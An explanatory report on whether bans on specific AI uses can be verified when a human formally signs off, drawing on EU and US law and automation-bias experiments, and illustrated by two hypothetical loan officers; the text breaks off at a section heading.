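# Can Bans on Specific AI Uses Be Verified When AI Advises and a Human Signs Off?

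## What would it take to verify a ban on an AI use?

Many rules about artificial intelligence (AI) forbid a machine from making certain decisions but allow it to advise the person who does. Such rules exist or are under discussion for launching nuclear weapons, choosing whom to attack in war and refusing somebody a loan. Each is a ban on a use because it forbids AI for a stated purpose but leaves the software legal. These bans still allow partial automation, in which AI does part of the work leading to a decision and a person formally makes it. The AI usually provides decision support, meaning a score, ranking, alert or recommendation for the person who decides.

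A ban on an AI use is hard to verify when a human signs off, because that person may only be approving what the AI proposed. A loan officer who confirms three hundred refusals a day without opening them has left the decisions to the software, even though each refusal carries the officer's name. Verification means gathering evidence that lets an outsider, such as a regulator, court or foreign government, judge whether people are keeping a rule. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) use "verifiability" for the extent to which states can determine whether others comply, and argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on it.

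### Uses, systems and capabilities

Some rules ban a system outright, and an inspector can prove a breach by finding the system. Others limit a capability, such as what a model can do or how much computing power a developer may train it with, and an inspector can test the model or count the chips. Much of the work on verifying AI agreements has focused on these two kinds of rule. *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, an account by the civil-society project CADE of a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes AI verification as the ability to attest independently to key properties of AI systems: how developers train them, what they can do, and whether safety testing was adequate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) likewise deals with rules on large-scale development and deployment. A credit model, by contrast, can run on one ordinary server, so its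 size wouldn't draw an inspector's attention.

When a ban covers a use, the same software may be legal in one office and illegal in another. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give an example from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act prohibits systems that infer emotions such as sadness in high-risk settings but allows systems that infer physical states such as fatigue. They ask what happens if the fatigue is a symptom of depression. Reading the code would not settle that, since the answer depends partly on what the employer wants the output for. Lending is harder still, because a bank may lawfully run its model on an applicant in order to decide on the loan, and show the officer the result. It breaks the ban only if it lets the result settle the decision.

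Verification also differs from enforcement, which is the response to a discovered breach, such as a fine, lawsuit or sanction. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, treats independent confirmation of compliance as a foundation for enforcement, but enforcement does not follow automatically. CESIM and GCSP (2018), two institutes that study arms control, observe that attempts to resolve real or alleged treaty breaches have failed or reached dead ends, partly because the parties' perceptions of non-compliance can differ radically. A ban on machine decisions invites that kind of dispute if its drafters never agreed on what makes a decision human. A regulator can also enforce related rules without verifying the ban itself. For example, it can punish a bank for failing to keep logs, which is easy to establish, without learning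 who or what decided the loans.

### One loan, from data to letter

Suppose a woman asks a bank for €10,000. Software first collects her account history, payslips and credit file. AI may help by reading figures off scanned documents or judging which of two people with the same name a debt belongs to. A model then uses the data to estimate the chance that she will not repay, say 14 per cent. The bank has set its system to advise against any loan with a risk above 12 per cent, so the officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse. The officer confirms it. The bank closes the application and sends a letter, and AI may well have written the letter and the reasons on file.

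*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a standard reference on automation, divides such work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the loan example, the officer only selects the decision, after the system has fixed which facts count and the bank has fixed how much risk is too much. Which step counts as the decision is both a legal and a technical question. The EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

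The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a recommendation already contains a series of choices made by the system. In its view, an operator who accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it has in effect automated the decision, which some scholars call "quasi-automation". The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. Where operators rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS recommends that organisations presume the system is operating autonomously and guard against its errors accordingly.

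That presumption is a prudent safety measure but weak evidence. Officers who often follow a tool's advice may be deferring to it, or they may have looked at each suspect themselves and reached the same view.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human oversight of a machine is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop can only stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts with no one to approve or stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, uses these categories for robotic weapons. It also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" when the supervision is so limited that the person might as well be absent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over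 the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and notes that case-by-case approval tends to become rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without any judgement that could have changed the result.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to control engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which signals run from sensors to a controller, instructions run back to the moving parts, and an operator can join the circuit. A loan decision has no such return path. They argue that the phrase, used loosely, mainly reassures people and hides what the human does day to day.

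Older scales of automation are more exact about who acts. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a scale with ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before acting. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human.

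Baum and Laux argue that the most important break in the scale, which the scale itself does not mark, lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 a decision takes effect only if a person approves it, while at level 6 it takes effect unless a person vetoes it. They use this causal difference to define a person as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second. An engineer could tell the two apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing. This test is awkward for anyone hoping to verify a ban, because a person who clicks "approve" on everything unread is still truly in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this and conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it.

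Their test also depends on where one draws the boundary of the decision. They give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route and brakes by itself in an emergency, so the driver's role differs from task to task. A bank could similarly require an officer to confirm every refusal while its software automatically screens out incomplete applications before the officer sees them. Whether a human decides every refusal then depends on whether screening out an application counts as refusing it.

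### Three facts about the human

An outsider who wants to know whether a person really decided might check whether that person acted, was able to judge, and could have changed the result by judging differently.

Evidence that a human acted is the easiest to get, because the act leaves a record, normally a user name, a time and a click. The record can mislead, since colleagues share passwords and a script can click a button, but ordinary security measures make both harder.

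A reviewer's ability to judge a case depends on time, information and authority. A single click does not record these working conditions, but an inspector can check them by dividing the hours in a shift by the number of cases, looking at what the screen displays and reading the job description. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists such conditions, including a maximum workload per shift, an explicit statement that operators may override the system, and the power to halt it without fear of reprisal. The EDPS offers the list for self-assessment and says it is not a formal compliance test.

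That modesty is warranted because conditions on paper can differ from those in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they also had excessive workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An inspector who had read only the rules would have recorded that the advisers had authority. Langer and colleagues see the same weakness in checklists generally. Checklists require few resources, but people who rely on them risk assuming that oversight works without establishing it. Testing how real reviewers respond to faulty outputs would provide better evidence, but it would take far more resources, and the findings might not apply to other workplaces.

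Even a reviewer with time, information and authority may fail to use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective reviewer: the power to affect what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An inspector can learn something about power and knowledge from a reviewer's working conditions, but much less about whether the reviewer has grown bored and stopped paying attention, or cares about finding mistakes.

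The remaining question is whether the human's judgement could have changed the result, which concerns events that did not happen. It has two parts. The first is whether the bank would have acted on a rejection if the officer had made one. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An inspector can investigate the first part by looking at what the bank did after past rejections, if there are any.

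The other part is whether the officer would have rejected the recommendation if it had been wrong. An approval doesn't show how the officer would have thought in a case that never arose. Even an attentive officer might have approved a wrong recommendation. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own view alongside a system from people whose judgement the system has partly formed. They describe a hospital clinician who, after long use of an early-warning system, has absorbed its approach to identifying danger. A loan officer who learned the trade from a model's scores could read every file carefully and still miss the same problems as the model. Psychologists call a more general form of this problem automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, without enough checking.

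### Two loan desks

Suppose two officers at the same bank, Meyer and Novak, use the same model. Each receives 100 recommendations in a week and confirms all of them. Meyer reads the application, payslips and credit file every time, forms a view, and concludes that the model is right. Novak opens each file, leaves it on the screen for six minutes while doing other work, and confirms the recommendation without reading anything. The bank's software drafts the written reasons for both officers. At the end of the week, their files look identical, down to the time recorded for each case, although only Meyer decided any of the cases.

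An officer who confirms 100 recommendations out of 100 may still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose the model errs in 1 case in 100, and Meyer, the careful officer, rejects 60 per cent of wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and no correct ones. Meyer's expected override rate, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes, is then 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.6 per cent. The chance that Meyer confirms every one of *n* recommendations is (1 − 0.006)ⁿ, which is about 55 per cent for 100 cases.

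Over 500 cases the chance falls to about 5 per cent, so an unbroken run starts to be evidence against a desk. But if the model errs only once in 1,000 cases, Meyer has a 74 per cent chance of confirming all 500, so agreement is less informative when the model is better. The outsider usually knows neither the model's true error rate nor the officer's catch rate. Novak can also break the run by rejecting a couple of files at random each week. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle (2026)* argues that declaring human oversight does not prove it exists, and that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. It calls for reviews of individual cases alongside the numbers.

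If both desks refuse the same people, the difference between them harms nobody as long as the model is right. But when a credit agency mixes up two people's debts, or applicants' circumstances are unlike any in the model's training data, Meyer will stop some of the bad refusals and Novak will stop none. Baum and Laux similarly say that when a person watches a system and rightly leaves it alone, the watching does not change that output, but the person would have resisted a defective one.

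To tell Meyer from Novak, an outsider needs cases in which the model is wrong. The outsider can wait for them to occur or run a seeded-error test, which means slipping recommendations known to be wrong into the officer's work and counting how many the officer rejects. Either method is at least conceivable at a large lender, which handles enough applications, but a nuclear command has no launch orders to sample.

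## Where do the rules draw the line between advising and deciding?

Lawmakers separate advice from decision in several ways. Some laws depend on whether a decision was based only on automation, and others on how much the machine's output influenced it. Some require a person to carry out a specific act, and others require a certain quality of judgement. One rule can treat Meyer, who reads every file, and Novak, who reads none, the same way, while another treats them differently. Few of these rules are outright bans. Most impose duties, such as giving notice or offering a review, when the machine played too large a part in a decision, so a bank has a reason to show that a person played a larger part.

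### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this right applied only if a person invoked it. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, explains that the Court of Justice settled this in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores by treating the article as a prohibition that applies by default. A company may leave such a decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

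If "solely" were read literally, a single human click would be enough to avoid the ban. In guidelines finalised in 2018, EU data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating a human role, and that a review counts only if it is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, the reviewer must have real discretion and use it, so checking a random sample or weeding out absurd results is not enough.

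Portugal's data protection authority applied similar reasoning in 2021 to a university that planned to monitor exams with software that scored students for likely cheating. The university argued that professors would still decide what to do. The authority disagreed, because the professors had no guidance on interpreting the scores and might routinely confirm them. The same year, Spain's authority found that Caixabank's profiling of customers fell outside Article 22, since employees used their own judgement on credit and prices. Mike concludes that a reviewer needs criteria for departing from the output and a genuine opportunity to do so.

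Under Article 22, Novak's refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies, while Meyer's fall outside the ban. Helbing treats a high rate of agreement with the software as a sign of automated decision-making, but not as proof. Mike cites with approval the legal scholar Sarra's reading, under which the company must prove that a person intervened in a way that would have altered the outcome. Read literally, this test would bring Meyer's refusals under the ban too, because a careful officer who agrees with a correct recommendation does not alter the outcome. The test makes more sense if the bank must show that the officer could have altered the outcome, but its files do not show that for either officer.

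The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", which is close to the EU authorities' reading. But UK law is less restrictive about such decisions, so a British bank has less need for Novak's signature. Unless a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, a company may generally leave it to software, as long as the company informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

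In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The draft clarifies that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. It keeps the word "solely", so adopting it would not settle whether Novak counts.

### How much the output weighed

Colorado's legislators chose a broader test in 2024. Their law covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* says a system met the test if it assisted the decision and could alter it. Both loan desks would have qualified. But the law never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and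 the governor signed a replacement in May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the Colorado AI Act and applies from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" decisions about loans, jobs, housing and other important matters. Software meets that test if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. A lender may still let software decide, but it must give notice, explain the software's role after a refusal and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

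To show that an output affected the outcome, someone has to establish what the officer would have done without it. To address this, Colorado's attorney general proposes in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that officials presume material influence if the output concerns the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision is consistent with it. The lender could then offer evidence to the contrary. All 200 decisions at the two desks would trigger the presumption, assuming that confirming a recommendation counts as reviewing it.

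In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it covers a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the AI. Meyer fits that description. But the presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the bank can do that more easily than an outsider. Crenshaw would instead consider whether the officer had authority, understood the subject, reviewed relevant information independently and could reject the result. Novak may meet all of these criteria except independent review, which is the hardest to check.

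The attorney general's office had suggested two versions of the rule. Under the stricter version, a lender's evidence could include a judgement the officer recorded before seeing the output. Neither desk has such a record, because the recommendation is on the screen from the start. Under the looser one, the lender could show that an officer with authority and expertise reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. Meyer did so, and Novak's identical files suggest Novak did too. Crenshaw's comments indicate that the interim draft of October 2026 adopted the looser version and kept the presumption.

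That choice makes independence easier to claim and gives banks less reason to create the more verifiable record. A computer log can show that an officer made a judgement before the output. If the queue mixed good and bad applicants, an officer who had to judge first but didn't read the applications would be guessing, and would disagree with the model often enough to be noticed.

California set a higher bar in rules that also apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover software that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Meyer meets all three conditions, but Novak does no analysis, so the bank would have to give Novak's applicants the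 notices and other rights in the rules. Novak's training records and job description would not reveal that the analysis was missing.

CCIA, a technology industry group, pressed Colorado to tighten its test. Its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) describes the test as a significantly lower threshold than California's. The lower threshold is easier to verify, because an inspector doesn't need to know what the officer was thinking to establish that the software produced a score and that the decision matched it. But the bank may owe the same notices for Meyer's careful work as for Novak's.

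### Crime prediction and preparatory tasks

In the EU's AI Act, "solely" describes what a prediction is based on, whereas in the GDPR it describes how a decision is made. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person) or on personality traits and characteristics. A police officer's signature therefore does not make a prohibited prediction legal. If Meyer and Novak were police analysts with such a tool, Meyer's careful reading would not by itself make the force's use of it legal.

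The prohibition has an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "already" gives an inspector an order of events to check. A dated case file could show that police had a witness statement before the tool produced a score, but not whether the statement or the score persuaded the officer. A police force might also add a token fact to the tool's inputs and argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on profiling. To test that argument, an inspector would have to run the tool with and without the added fact.

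The Act treats other systems as high-risk because of their purpose, even if a person makes the final decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes one that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist, and human resources staff then choose whom to hire. But Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt.

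*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies a gap in this exemption. The provider (the company that supplies the system) judges for itself whether the exemption applies, and no authority reviews that judgement before the system goes on sale. People may over-rely on software that its maker intended only as support, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that the software had not influenced them. The bank cannot use this gap, because Article 6 denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, and a credit model profiles every applicant.

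The securities industry wants a comparable carve-out in Colorado. In its *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Draft Rules September 3 2026* (2026), SIFMA asks the state to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. But the sorting determines which applicants a person looks at.

### The duty of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to disregard or override the output and to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They note that people can also distrust software too much, and they find nothing in the legislative history to explain why the Act singles out automation bias. One possible reason is that legislators would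 rather tolerate human mistakes than let decisions shift to machines.

Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the duty doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but the deployer, here the bank, controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both provider and deployer should have to address it, and that awareness measures must work. Otherwise a provider might do no more than put a warning in the manual.

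Automation bias is difficult to prove because a single decision rarely reveals it, and re-enacting a workplace's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert psychologists, who could examine working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Novak's time stamps would show no such signs, since they record six minutes per file.

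An expert may also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider sets a fairness threshold requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. If an employer invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's, so the tool misses the threshold. The person overseeing it might still judge the process fair, and with groups this small, inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. If it is unclear whether the output was wrong, the overseer's acceptance of it is poor evidence that the overseer was biased.

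At the loan desks, a regulator would examine the provider's design and the training and support the bank gave its officers. If both officers received the same training and support, the regulator would struggle to hold either company responsible for Novak's inattention without evidence from many cases. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when the provider and deployer have complied with the AI Act, so meeting these duties does not by itself make Novak's decisions human.

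The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and recruitment. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists this agreement among the signs of concern about overregulation that came before Colorado replaced its own AI law.

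### Acts, judgement and control

One paragraph of Article 14 requires a specific human act. When AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If lending had the same rule, the bank could pair Novak with another officer who reads nothing, and the log would look complete. Pledges that a human will take any decision to use nuclear weapons face a similar difficulty.

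Military rules more often require a certain quality of judgement. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. This makes a breach hard to prove, because an outsider must first establish which level was appropriate. The requirement also covers only what the design allows, so a weapon could meet it even if an operator approved every target without reviewing any of them.

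Many campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Governments have not agreed on a definition. Supporters of the phrase generally want the operator to understand the weapon and its surroundings, have time to judge, be able to intervene, and be accountable for the result.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), proposed two conditions for human control that do not depend on a person approving each action. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its situation. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A lending system could track the right reasons without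 an officer, and Novak's click would not help meet either condition. The conditions explain what is wrong with Novak's sign-off, but to apply them an inspector would have to study the system's design, the managers and the bank's lending policy as well as the officer.

Colorado's new law sets a more concrete standard for the review that a refused applicant can request. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". Meyer would meet this standard and Novak would not. But defaulting is a habit, so a single review would not reveal it.

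### Adding a signature

Suppose the bank's software at first decides 100 applications a week by itself. To avoid the rules on automated decisions, the bank hires and trains Novak, adds the power to override the software, and requires a signature on every file. The software still refuses the same people for the same reasons. The table applies the main wordings of the rules to this desk before and after the change, and to Meyer's desk.

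| Wording | Software alone | Novak signs | Meyer reads and signs | Evidence an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: "solely" automated | Banned unless an exception applies | Same, but looks human | Outside the ban | Whether the officer would have rejected a wrong recommendation |
| UK: "no meaningful human involvement" | Safeguards apply | Same, but looks human | Outside the rules | Whether the officer took a real part in the decision |
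| California: "substantially replaces" | Duties apply | Same, but looks human | Outside the rules | Whether the officer analysed the output and other information |
| Colorado: "materially influences" | Duties apply | Duties presumed to apply | Duties presumed to apply, unless the bank proves independence | The output and the matching decision, then the bank's evidence of independence |
| AI Act, Article 14: effective oversight | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply | System design, instructions and whether they work |
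| Two separate confirmations, if lending had such a rule | Breach | Breach, with one signature | Breach, with one signature | Two confirmations in the log, and whether each person checked |

Under the GDPR, the signature can leave applicants worse off than open automation would. When a bank openly automates a refusal on the basis of a contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a person look at it. Helbing notes that this right falls away once someone has reviewed the case on its merits. Novak has reviewed nothing, but the signature lets the bank claim that a review took place, and a refused applicant would have to contest that claim before getting a first real look at the file.

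## How often do people overrule the machine that advises them?

A regulator who has only signatures cannot tell how many loan officers work like Meyer and how many like Novak. Experiments offer some guidance, because the experimenter knows which recommendations are wrong and can count how many people reject them. Psychologists have run them since the 1990s, at first in flight simulators and later with doctors, teachers and civil servants. They have found no typical catch rate. In some studies, most people followed advice they could have recognised as wrong. In others, people ignored good advice or were fairly good at spotting bad scores.

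### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it, as when a loan officer confirms a refusal despite payslips showing that the model has the wrong income. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a loan officer approves a forged application because the software did not flag it.

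In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

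Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down an engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. The lower figure suggests that some of the pilots who followed the automated advice would have chosen the wrong engine without it.

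Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when a person follows the machine without looking at readily available evidence against it, and strong when the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Novak shows weak bias whenever a file contradicts the model. Meyer reads every file but could still show strong bias by trusting the model over a payslip that contradicts it. A record of which pages an officer scrolled through might reveal Novak's weak bias, but it would not reveal strong bias, because an officer with strong bias has looked at the evidence.

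On their account, a mistake is not automation bias if the person had an unreasonable workload or no evidence against the machine's advice. The distinction helps in deciding whom to blame. It matters less for a ban on machine decisions, because an officer with ten seconds per file leaves the decision to the software whether or not the resulting mistakes count as automation bias.

Omission errors are harder to interpret. A doctor who misses a tumour that the software did not flag may have taken the missing alert as reassurance, or may have searched the image carefully and still not seen it. Alberdi (2009), reviewing research on alerting systems, warns that calling these errors "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of them and lead to ineffective remedies.

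### Doctors and teachers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 to 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong, and experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The experiment does not show whether the radiologists would have deferred just as much to a colleague.

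Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI. The suggested score was always wrong, either too harsh for work that deserved 8 or too lenient for work that deserved 2. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, which made the right score easy to work out. The teachers then gave their own score.

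A teacher who left the harsh score unchanged would have ended up 3 points from the correct score. On average, teachers ended up 1.39 points away when they thought a colleague had given the score and 1.59 points away when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the human label. For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference.

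The teachers were far from passive, and the AI label made them only somewhat more deferential. But the error was very easy to see, and they still left a good part of it in place under either label. They had little at stake, as the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity per completed survey. Goulas and colleagues note that real grading involves more ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could make people rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

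The harsh scores are the closest parallel to a loan refusal. If loan officers behaved like these teachers, they would defer more to the software when it wrongly turned somebody down. Whether they do is an open question, because a bank loses money on a bad loan, while nobody loses money when a teacher gives a generous mark.

### Friend or foe

In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments that simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw a series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. They could change their minds before deciding whether to fire. The researchers had told them the robot could be wrong, and its advice was random. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per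 cent to about 50 per cent.

The participants were not soldiers, and nobody died. The images were hard to remember, so listening to an adviser made some sense, but this adviser's advice was worthless. The most useful part of the study for verification is that each participant gave a judgement before receiving the advice, so the researchers could see every reversal. Recording a judgement first, as Colorado's stricter draft rule would have encouraged lenders to do, does not stop people from deferring to the advice afterwards, but it leaves evidence that they did.

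In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave a similar task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Goulas and colleagues found a different pattern among teachers. The AI label had a clear effect on those who felt confident with technology and no detectable effect on those who did not, though the researchers advise caution about these subgroup differences. Confidence with technology also does not mean knowing how AI fails, so an inspector should not treat either a young, technically minded workforce or an experienced one as proof of good oversight.

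### People who distrust the machine

Some people reject machine advice too readily, which is called algorithm aversion. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) contrasts two well-known results. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, while Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. The results are compatible, because a person can trust a system by default and lose that trust after seeing it make an error. An officer might therefore overrule the system much more often after one embarrassing case, even if the officer's judgement hasn't improved.

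People can also trust themselves too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid participants to classify statements as true or false with the help of an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. When the AI was confident, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They overruled it mostly because they overrated their own information, and only to a small extent because they underrated the AI's. They also put less effort into checking when the AI was confident. People can therefore overrule the AI even when they've made less effort to check, so an override does not prove that somebody studied the case.

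In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public-sector decisions in the Netherlands by comparing how far participants followed the same prediction when it came from an algorithm and from a human expert. Neither their first experiment, with 605 participants, nor their second, with 904, showed greater deference to the algorithm. In the second, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned (selective adherence), whether the advice came from the algorithm or the human expert. This pattern did not reappear among 1,345 civil servants, whom the researchers tested shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped the authorities wrongly accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud.

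Selective adherence would complicate a seeded-error test. An officer might reject most wrong recommendations to refuse applicants from one ethnic group but accept most of those about another, and the average catch rate would hide the difference. The test would need enough wrong recommendations about each group to compare the two.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These were experienced workers doing their real jobs, and they had information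 from the call that the model lacked. Meyer, by contrast, mostly sees the same documents as the bank's software. An officer who also interviewed applicants would have a better chance of noticing a bad score.

Across many tasks, people and machines each add something to the other's work, but less than one might hope. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If people reliably knew when to overrule the machine, the combination should at least have matched the better of the two.

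### Explanations and warnings

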